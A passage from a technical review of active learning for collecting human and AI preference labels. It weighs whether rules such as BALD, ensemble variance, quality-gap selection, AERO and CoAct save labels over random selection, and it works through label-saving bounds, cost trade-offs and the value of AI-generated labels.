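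Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, which uses no ensemble, so their result is little evidence about ensemble variance, BALD or double Thompson sampling. They also compared win rates only at the end of training, so they could have missed a rule that reached the same win rate with fewer labels. They sampled all the responses from one model, which probably left few large gaps for the gap rule to select.

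### An uneven record on other text tasks

Random selection also did about as well as Gleave and Irving's rules and plain BALD on human preference labels. Results on older text tasks were similarly mixed.

Siddhant and Lipton (2018) reported in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* that active rules beat random selection in every setting they tried. In named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text), their models needed only 20% of the data to reach 98% to 99% of their full-data performance. Random selection needed 50%, so the active rules saved 60% of the labels.

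Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used a similar setup and found less benefit from active learning. Named-entity recognition again improved consistently, but by less than 2 points. In text classification, an active rule beat random selection in only 60.9% of comparisons. At least one of their rules won in 75% of cases, but a developer has to choose a rule in advance and can't recover the labeling effort if the choice is wrong. The same problem affects preference experiments that test many rules and report the best.

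Small details also affected the results. Lowell and colleagues' first results differed considerably from Siddhant and Lipton's, and much of the difference came from using different pretrained word vectors.

### Matching the test data

Most experiments test a model on data from the same source as the pool, so a random sample contains the same mix of cases as the test data. A selected sample usually doesn't.

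Suppose a reward model can learn only one length preference, short or long, for all prompts. People prefer the shorter response on the 80% of prompts that ask for a fact and the longer one on the 20% that ask for an explanation. A random sample would teach the model to prefer short responses, which is right 80% of the time. If an acquisition function took 60% of its pairs from the explanation prompts, the model would learn to prefer long responses and be right only 20% of the time. A more flexible reward model could learn both preferences, so the mix of prompts would matter much less.

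The entropy score that Oh and colleagues used may shift the mix in this way. It sums the negative log-probabilities of the words in a response, so it tends to favour prompts with long responses. Siddhant and Lipton divided a similar score by length to avoid this.

The evidence from preference data is mixed. Plain BALD beat random selection on news summaries but not on Reddit ones, which a mismatch with the test data could explain. However, Gleave and Irving's rules did not beat random selection on either. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random selection on held-out pairs from the same dataset, so random selection can be beaten even when it matches the test data.

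### Variety at no cost

An acquisition function can keep choosing pairs that test the same thing, whereas a random sample rarely contains many similar pairs. Oh and colleagues suspect that this diversity is why random selection performed so well, but they did not measure how varied the selected pairs were.

Melo and colleagues provide better evidence. On Reddit data, BALD alone saved no labels, but adding a bonus for unfamiliar prompts produced a 33% saving. Zhao and Jun show the problem in an artificial pool of 100 pairs described by 15 features. In 60 pairs, one response was clearly better, and the two responses also differed along a random direction unrelated to the reward, with a separate direction for each pair. In the other 40, the two responses were close in quality, and all 40 pairs shared a single direction unrelated to the reward.

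Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the closely matched pairs and collected few labels with information about the other directions. After 20,000 labels, the winner was clear for significantly fewer pairs than with any other method, including random selection. Zhao and Jun built the pool to have this structure, so the experiment shows how uncertainty sampling can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

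### Pairs that people label inconsistently

If a pair is uncertain because people disagree about it, its label reveals less. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) relates the saving from uncertainty sampling to the error rate that remains when the model is trained on all the data. The result is for logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward.

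As in optimal design, the information from a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response is preferred. Uncertainty sampling picks pairs with p near 0.5, where p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25. A random pair provides, on average, the pool's mean value of p(1 − p). Dividing 0.25 by that mean gives roughly how many times as many labels random selection needs for the same information.

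The average is related to the error rate. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the model is wrong about a pair with a probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) always lies between half of that number and the whole of it. With an error rate of e, the average of p(1 − p) is therefore between e/2 and e, and random selection needs between 1/(4e) and 1/(2e) times as many labels. In terms of label savings:

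1 − 4e ≤ label saving ≤ 1 − 2e

The saving can't be negative in this calculation, because p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25.

| Error rate with all the data | Smallest saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 38% | 0% | 24% |

The last two rows are typical of preference data. The simulated labeller in the Gemini Nano experiment mispredicted about 25% of human choices, and Gleave and Irving's main reward model mispredicted 38% even after training on all the comparisons.

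Mussmann and Liang also tested uncertainty sampling on 21 real datasets, none of them about preferences between responses. The ratio of labels needed by random selection to those needed by uncertainty sampling had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the error rate. Where the error rate was below 10%, random selection needed at least three times as many labels.

For preference pairs, even the range in the table may be optimistic. The calculation assumes that the two responses in a pair with p near 0.5 differ as much in their other features as those in a pair with a clear winner. Near-identical responses like E and F violate this assumption.

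Noise is a weaker explanation for the failure of ensemble variance, which is designed to avoid noisy pairs. It probably doesn't explain Oh and colleagues' result either, because their rule selected pairs with large gaps rather than small ones, and their judge was a reward model, which gives a response the same score every time.

### Little left to gain

Oh and colleagues favour another explanation, that modern language models have already learned most of what they need in pretraining. On this view, preference training mainly adjusts a model's style, so almost any reasonable set of pairs will work. They point out that random selection still beat the active rule on UltraFeedback when they changed the labeller from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, so poor labels probably don't explain why the active rule did worse.

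Earlier work fits this view. Muldrew and colleagues' gap rule helped GPT-2 and Pythia, which are older and weaker models. But Muldrew and colleagues also used fewer than 1,000 labels and retrained from the original weights after each batch, so pretraining may not explain the difference.

Some of Oh and colleagues' own results are hard to reconcile with the idea that there is little to gain from choosing pairs carefully. If that were true, random and active selection should have led to about the same performance. Instead, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85% with randomly selected pairs and 66% with those selected by the active rule, so the choice of pairs mattered a great deal. Active selection has also helped other modern models. Zhao and Jun saw gains using features from Gemma 2, and Melikidze and colleagues' gap rules improved an eight-billion-parameter model.

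### Pairs chosen for a different model

A developer who pays for 20,000 human labels will probably want to train next year's reward model on them too, but an acquisition function picks pairs that are informative for the current model.

Lowell and colleagues tested this with three kinds of text classifier, training one classifier on examples that another had selected based on its own uncertainty. The selected examples gave better results than random ones in only 37.5% of cases. In one of the worst cases, on customer reviews, one type of neural network had an accuracy of 74.1% with random examples and 65.2% with examples selected by a committee of networks of another type. Selection by a different model worked better for named-entity recognition, where it consistently beat random selection.

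Those classifiers had very different designs. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that data selected with one pretrained transformer generally transfer reasonably well to another, but that the gains can vanish or turn into losses if the two models generalise differently.

This problem can't explain Oh and colleagues' null result, because the model that selected the pairs also trained on them. It is more relevant to Melikidze and colleagues, who selected pairs with reward heads on one model and trained another, but still saw clear gains for DPO.

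Melo and colleagues measured their 33% saving with the same kind of heads, on the same features, that they used to select the pairs. A useful test would be to train two reward models built on a different language model, one on BAL-PM's 24,000 pairs and the other on 24,000 random pairs, and compare them.

### How much could any rule gain?

We could weigh these explanations more easily if we knew how much the best possible selection could gain on a given pool. If even that barely beat random selection, there would be little point in designing better acquisition functions for the pool, whereas a large gain would mean the existing rules were at fault. One way to estimate the gain is the greedy search that Gleave and Irving proposed, which uses all the labels and repeatedly adds whichever pair most improves accuracy on held-out pairs. The final comparison with random selection should use a separate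 test set, because the search will partly choose pairs that happen to suit the held-out ones.

No one seems to have published such a measurement for preference pairs. One obstacle is the amount of computation, since each step requires training a separate reward model for every remaining pair. Choosing 4,096 of the 92,858 Reddit pairs would take about 370 million training runs. Considering only 16 random pairs at each step, as Gleave and Irving's active rules did, would reduce this to about 65,000, which is feasible if only a small head has to be retrained.

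Similar searches on other tasks have found considerable room for improvement. *Towards Understanding the Behaviors of Optimal Deep Active Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes a search over whole sequences of examples. The search improved on random selection by an average of 7.53% across three vision and language tasks, while the best practical rules improved on random selection by only 1.49%. The search's advantage also held for pretrained models, which is some evidence that pretraining still leaves something to gain.

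*BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) made the search practical for large image datasets. Testing every possible batch is infeasible, because even a pool of 1,000 examples contains about 10²³ batches of ten. *BoSS* instead uses several acquisition functions to propose batches, retrains only the last layer on each, and keeps the batch that gives the highest accuracy. Existing acquisition functions fell well short of that accuracy, especially on large datasets with many classes, and none was best throughout training. One could apply the same method to preference pairs, using rules such as BALD, D-optimal design and random selection to propose batches.

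However, a greedy search isn't a true upper bound, because it picks whatever helps most at the next step, which may not be best in the long run. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) reports that its greedy search often reached a point where adding any single example would have lowered test performance, so the next choice was essentially random.

Koshorek, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations*, give an example of how such a search can fail. Their model had to find the phrases in a sentence that answer questions about a verb. At each step, the search tried five random sentences with their labels and kept the one that most improved performance on held-out data. With 500 labelled sentences, it scored 59.9, compared with 58.5 for random selection. Choosing the longest of the five sentences, without using their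 labels, scored 60.0.

Koshorek and colleagues found that the search selected different sentences when they changed the random seed for training. Differences between candidates were therefore partly due to chance in training, not the value of the sentences. Averaging several training runs per candidate would reduce this effect but take more compute. A large gain from a greedy search is good evidence that better selection is possible, but a small gain doesn't rule it out.

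Noisy preference labels cause the opposite error. Suppose 84% of people prefer the first response in each of many pairs. A search that uses the labels can keep only the pairs where the labeller agreed with the majority. This removes noise that no real acquisition function could remove, because it has to select pairs before they are labelled. To avoid this, one could compute the accuracy after training on each of a pair's two possible labels, then score the pair by the average, weighted by how likely each label is. Gleave and Irving's oracle, the reward model they trained on all the human comparisons, could supply those probabilities.

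## Comparing the reported savings and their costs

If a method saves a fraction s of the labels, its comparator needs 1 / (1 − s) times as many. Savings of 33%, 68% and 90% therefore correspond to ratios of 1.5, 3.1 and 10, and a method that needs one sixth of the data saves 83%. The table gives the main results on both scales.

| Study | Rule | Chosen from | Labeller | Comparator | Measure | Label saving | Ratio |
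|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Ensemble variance | 16 random pairs at a time | People | Random selection | Accuracy | No significant gain | – |
| Melo and colleagues | BAL-PM | Pool of 92,858 pairs | People | Random selection | Log-likelihood, Reddit | 33% | 1.5 |
| Melo and colleagues | BAL-PM | Same pool | People | Random selection | Log-likelihood, news | 68% | 3.1 |
| Melo and colleagues | BAL-PM | Same pool | People | The whole pool | Log-likelihood, Reddit | 74% | 3.9 |
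| Muldrew and colleagues | Quality gap | One new pair per prompt | GPT-4 | Random selection | Win rate, film reviews | About 43% | 1.8 |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling | 100 responses | Simulated labeller | Random selection | Win rate | About 90% | 10 |
| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble variance with continual updating | 16 responses | Simulated labeller | Offline RLHF | Win rate | Over 90% | Over 10 |
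| Melikidze and colleagues | Quality gap, for DPO | 30 responses | Large language model | Random selection | Four benchmarks | 83–92% | 6–12 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Quality gap, for reward models | 30 responses | Large language model | Full dataset with its original pairs | RewardBench 2 | About 33% | 1.5 |
| Oh and colleagues | Entropy and quality gap | Responses from the model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random selection | Win rate | No consistent gain | – |

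Some positive results are missing from this comparison because the researchers published them only as curves, including those for D-optimal design in Shen and colleagues' tests and for Zhao and Jun's greedy rule.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The savings over random selection reached 68% with human labels and about 90% with labels from models. The type of labeller may explain part of this difference, because the simulated labellers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and people may not. But the experiments with human labels also selected from fixed pools, while the others selected among newly generated responses, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

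The label saving also depends on the performance level at which it is measured. In Muldrew and colleagues' film-review experiment, the quality-gap rule saved about 43% of the labels at a win rate of 82%, but about 27% at 87%. In the Gemini Nano experiment, the saving seemed to grow with the performance level instead.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold gain in label efficiency, a 90% saving, combines the effects of continual updating and selection, which multiply. As a hypothetical example, if updating alone made labels five times as efficient, selection would account for the remaining factor of two, a saving of 50%. If updating contributed a factor of eight, selection would have saved only 20%.

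Which labels help most also depends on the measure, so a rule could do well on one measure and add nothing on another. Log-likelihood depends on how accurate the predicted probabilities are, whereas the win rate in the Gemini Nano experiment depended only on finding the best response. The benchmark scores also depend on how well DPO turns the pairs into a better language model.

The table leaves out the 1,000-fold gain (a 99.9% saving) that Asghari and colleagues project for a million labels, because it is an extrapolation.

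### When selection pays for itself

Gleave and Irving assume that each comparison takes five minutes. At that rate, 100,000 labels take about 8,300 hours, and needing 33% fewer labels would save about 2,750 hours, or 1.3 years of full-time work. At 30 seconds per comparison, the same reduction would save only 275 hours.

Selection pays if

s × N × t > C

where N is the number of labels random selection would need, t is the time per label and C is the extra cost of selection, expressed in hours of labelling. Suppose an engineer spends 160 hours building and tuning the system, and an hour of engineering costs the same as an hour of labelling. With 100,000 labels at five minutes each, the system has to save only 2% of them to break even. With 2,000 labels, it would have to save 96%, so a small project should probably select at random.

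BAL-PM needs little compute time compared with the labeling time it can save. Computing features takes a few hours with the seven-billion-parameter model or about four days with the larger ones, and a run then takes about a day on one GPU. If the 33% saving holds at 24,000 labels, a run that ends there saves roughly 12,000 labels compared with random selection. At five minutes per label, that is about 1,000 hours of work.

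Paying labellers to wait during model updates can cost much more. BAL-PM collects its labels in 75 rounds, so if a run takes a day of computing, each round takes about 19 minutes. Each labeller would be paid for 24 hours of waiting over the whole run, and with about 40 labellers this would cancel out the entire saving. Developers could avoid this by giving labellers other work during the updates, or by preparing the next batch before the current labels arrive. Preparing batches early means choosing pairs with an older reward model, which might reduce the saving.

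Candidate-set methods must also generate and score extra responses. Singhal and colleagues report this overhead for AERO, which sends only some prompts to the labeller, and for online DPO with two random responses per prompt. Each run processed 64,000 prompts with a one-billion-parameter model.

| Per run | Online DPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 128,000 | 1,280,000 |
| Labels requested | 64,000 | 27,300 |
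| GPU-hours | About 22 | About 53 |
| Elapsed time on two GPUs | About 11 hours | About 27 hours |

AERO used about 31 more GPU-hours and 36,700 fewer labels. If people had supplied those labels at five minutes each, each extra GPU-hour would have saved about 99 hours of labelling. Even if a larger language model needed 50 times as many extra GPU-hours, each would still save about two hours of labelling.

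If a model can supply labels cheaply, labelling every pair may be more economical than selecting which pairs to label. AERO used about three seconds of GPU time and 31 extra responses for each label it avoided. The labeller in this experiment was an eight-billion-parameter reward model, which can probably score two responses in much less than three seconds, so selection saved labels but probably not compute. Oh and colleagues' active rule had a similar problem, because it took about 20 times as long per cycle as random selection.

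### What an AI label is worth

A cheap label is still a poor bargain if it is wrong too often. Xu and colleagues analyse this for CoAct, a system that combines labels from an outside labeller with labels from the model in training. They assume that an AI label is the opposite of the correct one with probability ε, independently of the pair. They then count each AI label as

(1 − 2ε)²

clean labels. With an error rate of 10%, an AI label is worth 0.64 clean labels. At 25% it is worth 0.25, and at 50% it is worth nothing.

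Their theorem treats this as the actual value, but their proof only shows that it is a maximum. An AI label reaches the maximum on an evenly matched pair. On a pair that people would decide the same way 95% of the time, a 25% error rate reduces the value to about 0.06. Clean labels on such a pair are nearly always the same, so random errors hide most of the information that a rare exception would provide.

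Even at 0.06, AI labels could be worth buying if they cost a hundredth as much as human ones. A more serious problem is that AI errors may not be random. If an AI labeller always favours the longer response, the reward model will learn to do the same, however many labels are collected. This is the main argument for a mixed system, in which people label the pairs the AI is likely to get wrong.

### AERO: sending people the disputed prompts

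AERO counts the votes of 20 reward heads for the best of 20 responses to each prompt. The score is the entropy of the votes:

VE = −Σ v_j ln v_j

where v_j is the share of the heads that vote for response j. The score is zero if all the heads choose the same response, and 0.69 if they divide equally between two.

A procedure called Otsu's method then divides each batch of 128 prompts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. It chooses the threshold that maximises w₀w₁(u₀ − u₁)², where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the batch and u₀ and u₁ are their mean scores. The two groups get different kinds of pairs:

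| Votes | Pair selected | Label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One random head's favourite, and the response whose predicted difference from it varies most across heads | The outside labeller |
| Mostly agreed | The two responses with the most one-sided average prediction | The ensemble's average prediction |

AERO also discards pairs for which the individual heads predict a preference probability close to 50%. The language model trains with DPO on both the outside labels and the labels predicted by the reward heads, while the heads train only on the outside labels. In the first eight rounds, every label comes from the outside labeller because the heads have too little data to make useful predictions.

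Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO and with SEA, the full method from *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. SEA also uses some ensemble labels but sends about 70% of prompts to the labeller. The table gives final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of outside labels in brackets.

| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
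| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and performed about as well or better. Each 8B result comes from a single run. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, AERO's 8B model had a style-adjusted score of 17.2%, compared with 17.0% before any preference training, which is almost no evidence of improvement.

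Singhal and colleagues tested whether the votes mattered by sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random. Across three seeds with the 1B model, AERO had a higher average win rate than random routing at every label count they compared, and its overall curve was higher in each of the three paired runs. This is good evidence that vote entropy chose better prompts than chance, but they did not report how many labels it saved over random routing.

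They also replaced the automatic threshold with fixed shares, in one run each:

| Share of prompts sent to the labeller | Labels | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| Automatic threshold (three runs) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Sending only 15% of prompts to the labeller reduced the labels by a further 62% without lowering the win rate, so the automatic threshold used far more labels than necessary. Because the win rate stayed flat, outside labels may also have mattered little after the first 10,000. A run that sent a random 15% of prompts to the labeller would help show whether the votes still made a difference at that level.

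In a separate check on 6,381 pairs, the ensemble's labels matched the outside labeller's only 76.4% of the time, even though AERO had chosen the pairs on which the ensemble was most confident. The outside labeller was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same pair, so all the mismatches were errors by the ensemble. Nobody has yet tested AERO with human labels, whose noise would make the heads' predictions less reliable.

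### CoAct: checking answers that look reliable

CoAct has the language model answer each problem eight times instead of using a reward ensemble. It pairs a response that has the most common final answer with one that has the least common, and initially assumes the first is better. It treats the pair as reliable if at least four or five of the eight answers agree, depending on the dataset.

In each round, CoAct sends 300 pairs to an outside labeller. Half are the pairs with the least agreement. The other half come from the reliable group, because a model can repeat the same mistake eight times. To find such cases, CoAct picks the problems whose internal features in the model are furthest from those of problems the model has already answered correctly. The model then trains on the checked pairs, the remaining reliable pairs and new problems that it writes itself.

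Xu and colleagues describe this as collaboration between people and AI, but GPT-5 supplied the outside labels, using reference answers. After four rounds, and 1,200 outside labels, CoAct beat random selection on all three tasks with Llama 3 8B. An ablation without self-labels or new problems helps to isolate the contribution of selection:

| Task | Random selection | CoAct's selection alone | Full CoAct |
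|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Physics | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

Most of CoAct's advantage in mathematics came from adding training data that needed no outside label. Selection accounts for only about 2 points of its 9-point lead on grade-school mathematics and none of its lead on competition mathematics. Selection seems to matter more in physics, but the 3.9-point gain there represents about six problems on a 156-problem test.

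The full system also trained on pairs labelled by the model, whereas the random baseline trained only on its 300 labelled pairs per round. Xu and colleagues did not test random routing, in which the labeller would check 300 random pairs and the model would label the rest. Without that test, we can't tell from the full results how many labels CoAct's routing saved.

On competition mathematics, whether CoAct saved labels also depended on the performance level being matched. Random selection reached 11.4% with 300 labels, and interpolation suggests that CoAct needed about 670, more than twice as many. But CoAct needed about 750 labels to match the 12.1% that random selection reached with 1,200, a saving of 37%. Xu and colleagues attribute the slow start to unreliable self-labels from a model that could initially solve fewer than 5% of the problems.

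CoAct's search for repeated mistakes worked well. In the last round on grade-school mathematics, 83% of the reliable-looking pairs it sent for checking had the wrong label, while GPT-5 disagreed with only 19% of all the self-labels in that round. If the 83% rate held in later rounds, reversing these labels without checking them would give the right label 83% of the time. A labeller would then be more useful on pairs with an error rate closer to 50%.

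### Estimating where an AI judge is ignorant

AERO and CoAct both rely on disagreement between predictions or answers. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, instead estimates how many human labels an AI judge's prediction is worth. The judge predicts what share of people would choose each answer. If the prediction is worth λ labels and people have supplied n real ones, the revised estimate for an answer is

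m = (λq + c) / (λ + n)

where q is the judge's predicted share and c is the number of people who chose that answer. A regression on the existing labels estimates λ for each item.

If λ is 5 and the estimate is evenly split between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 whether people have supplied no labels or ten. But another label should reduce the expected squared error about seven times as much when there are no labels, because the estimate then rests on the equivalent of 5 labels instead of 15. Lail's main rule ranks items by the information gain from another label, the same quantity as BALD.

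The first test used 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known probabilities. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read descriptions that revealed different amounts about each die. The estimated epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the randomness of the die. The 0.66 is well above the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for ensemble variance, but Lail's regression was also given a measure of how informative each description was, which nobody could supply so precisely for real preference pairs.

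The judge's own confidence was useless for routing. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description was informative enough to make the predictions almost perfect.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By design, items started with zero to ten visible labels. Each rule then selected 10% of the 3,113 items for more labels. Lail measured how much these labels reduced the total difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing each answer.

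| Rule | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Information gain | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels first | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Judge's stated confidence | 8.1 |

Information gain removed 83% more error per expert label than entropy, which did no better than random choice. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did almost as well as information gain, and the difference of 0.7 has a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1. Lail's planned main comparison, between entropy and a related score for the value of a label, was inconclusive. The 83% comes from an exploratory comparison among seven rules.

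The count rule did well because the judge's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every item, so items differed mainly in how many labels they already had. In most preference experiments, every unlabelled pair starts with zero labels, so a count rule can't rank them. Lail's method would also have little advantage over entropy there unless the judge's predictions were worth many more labels on some pairs than on others. Testing this would require many human labels per pair, both on subjects where the judge predicts well and on subjects where it predicts poorly. Lail knows of no public dataset that has these.
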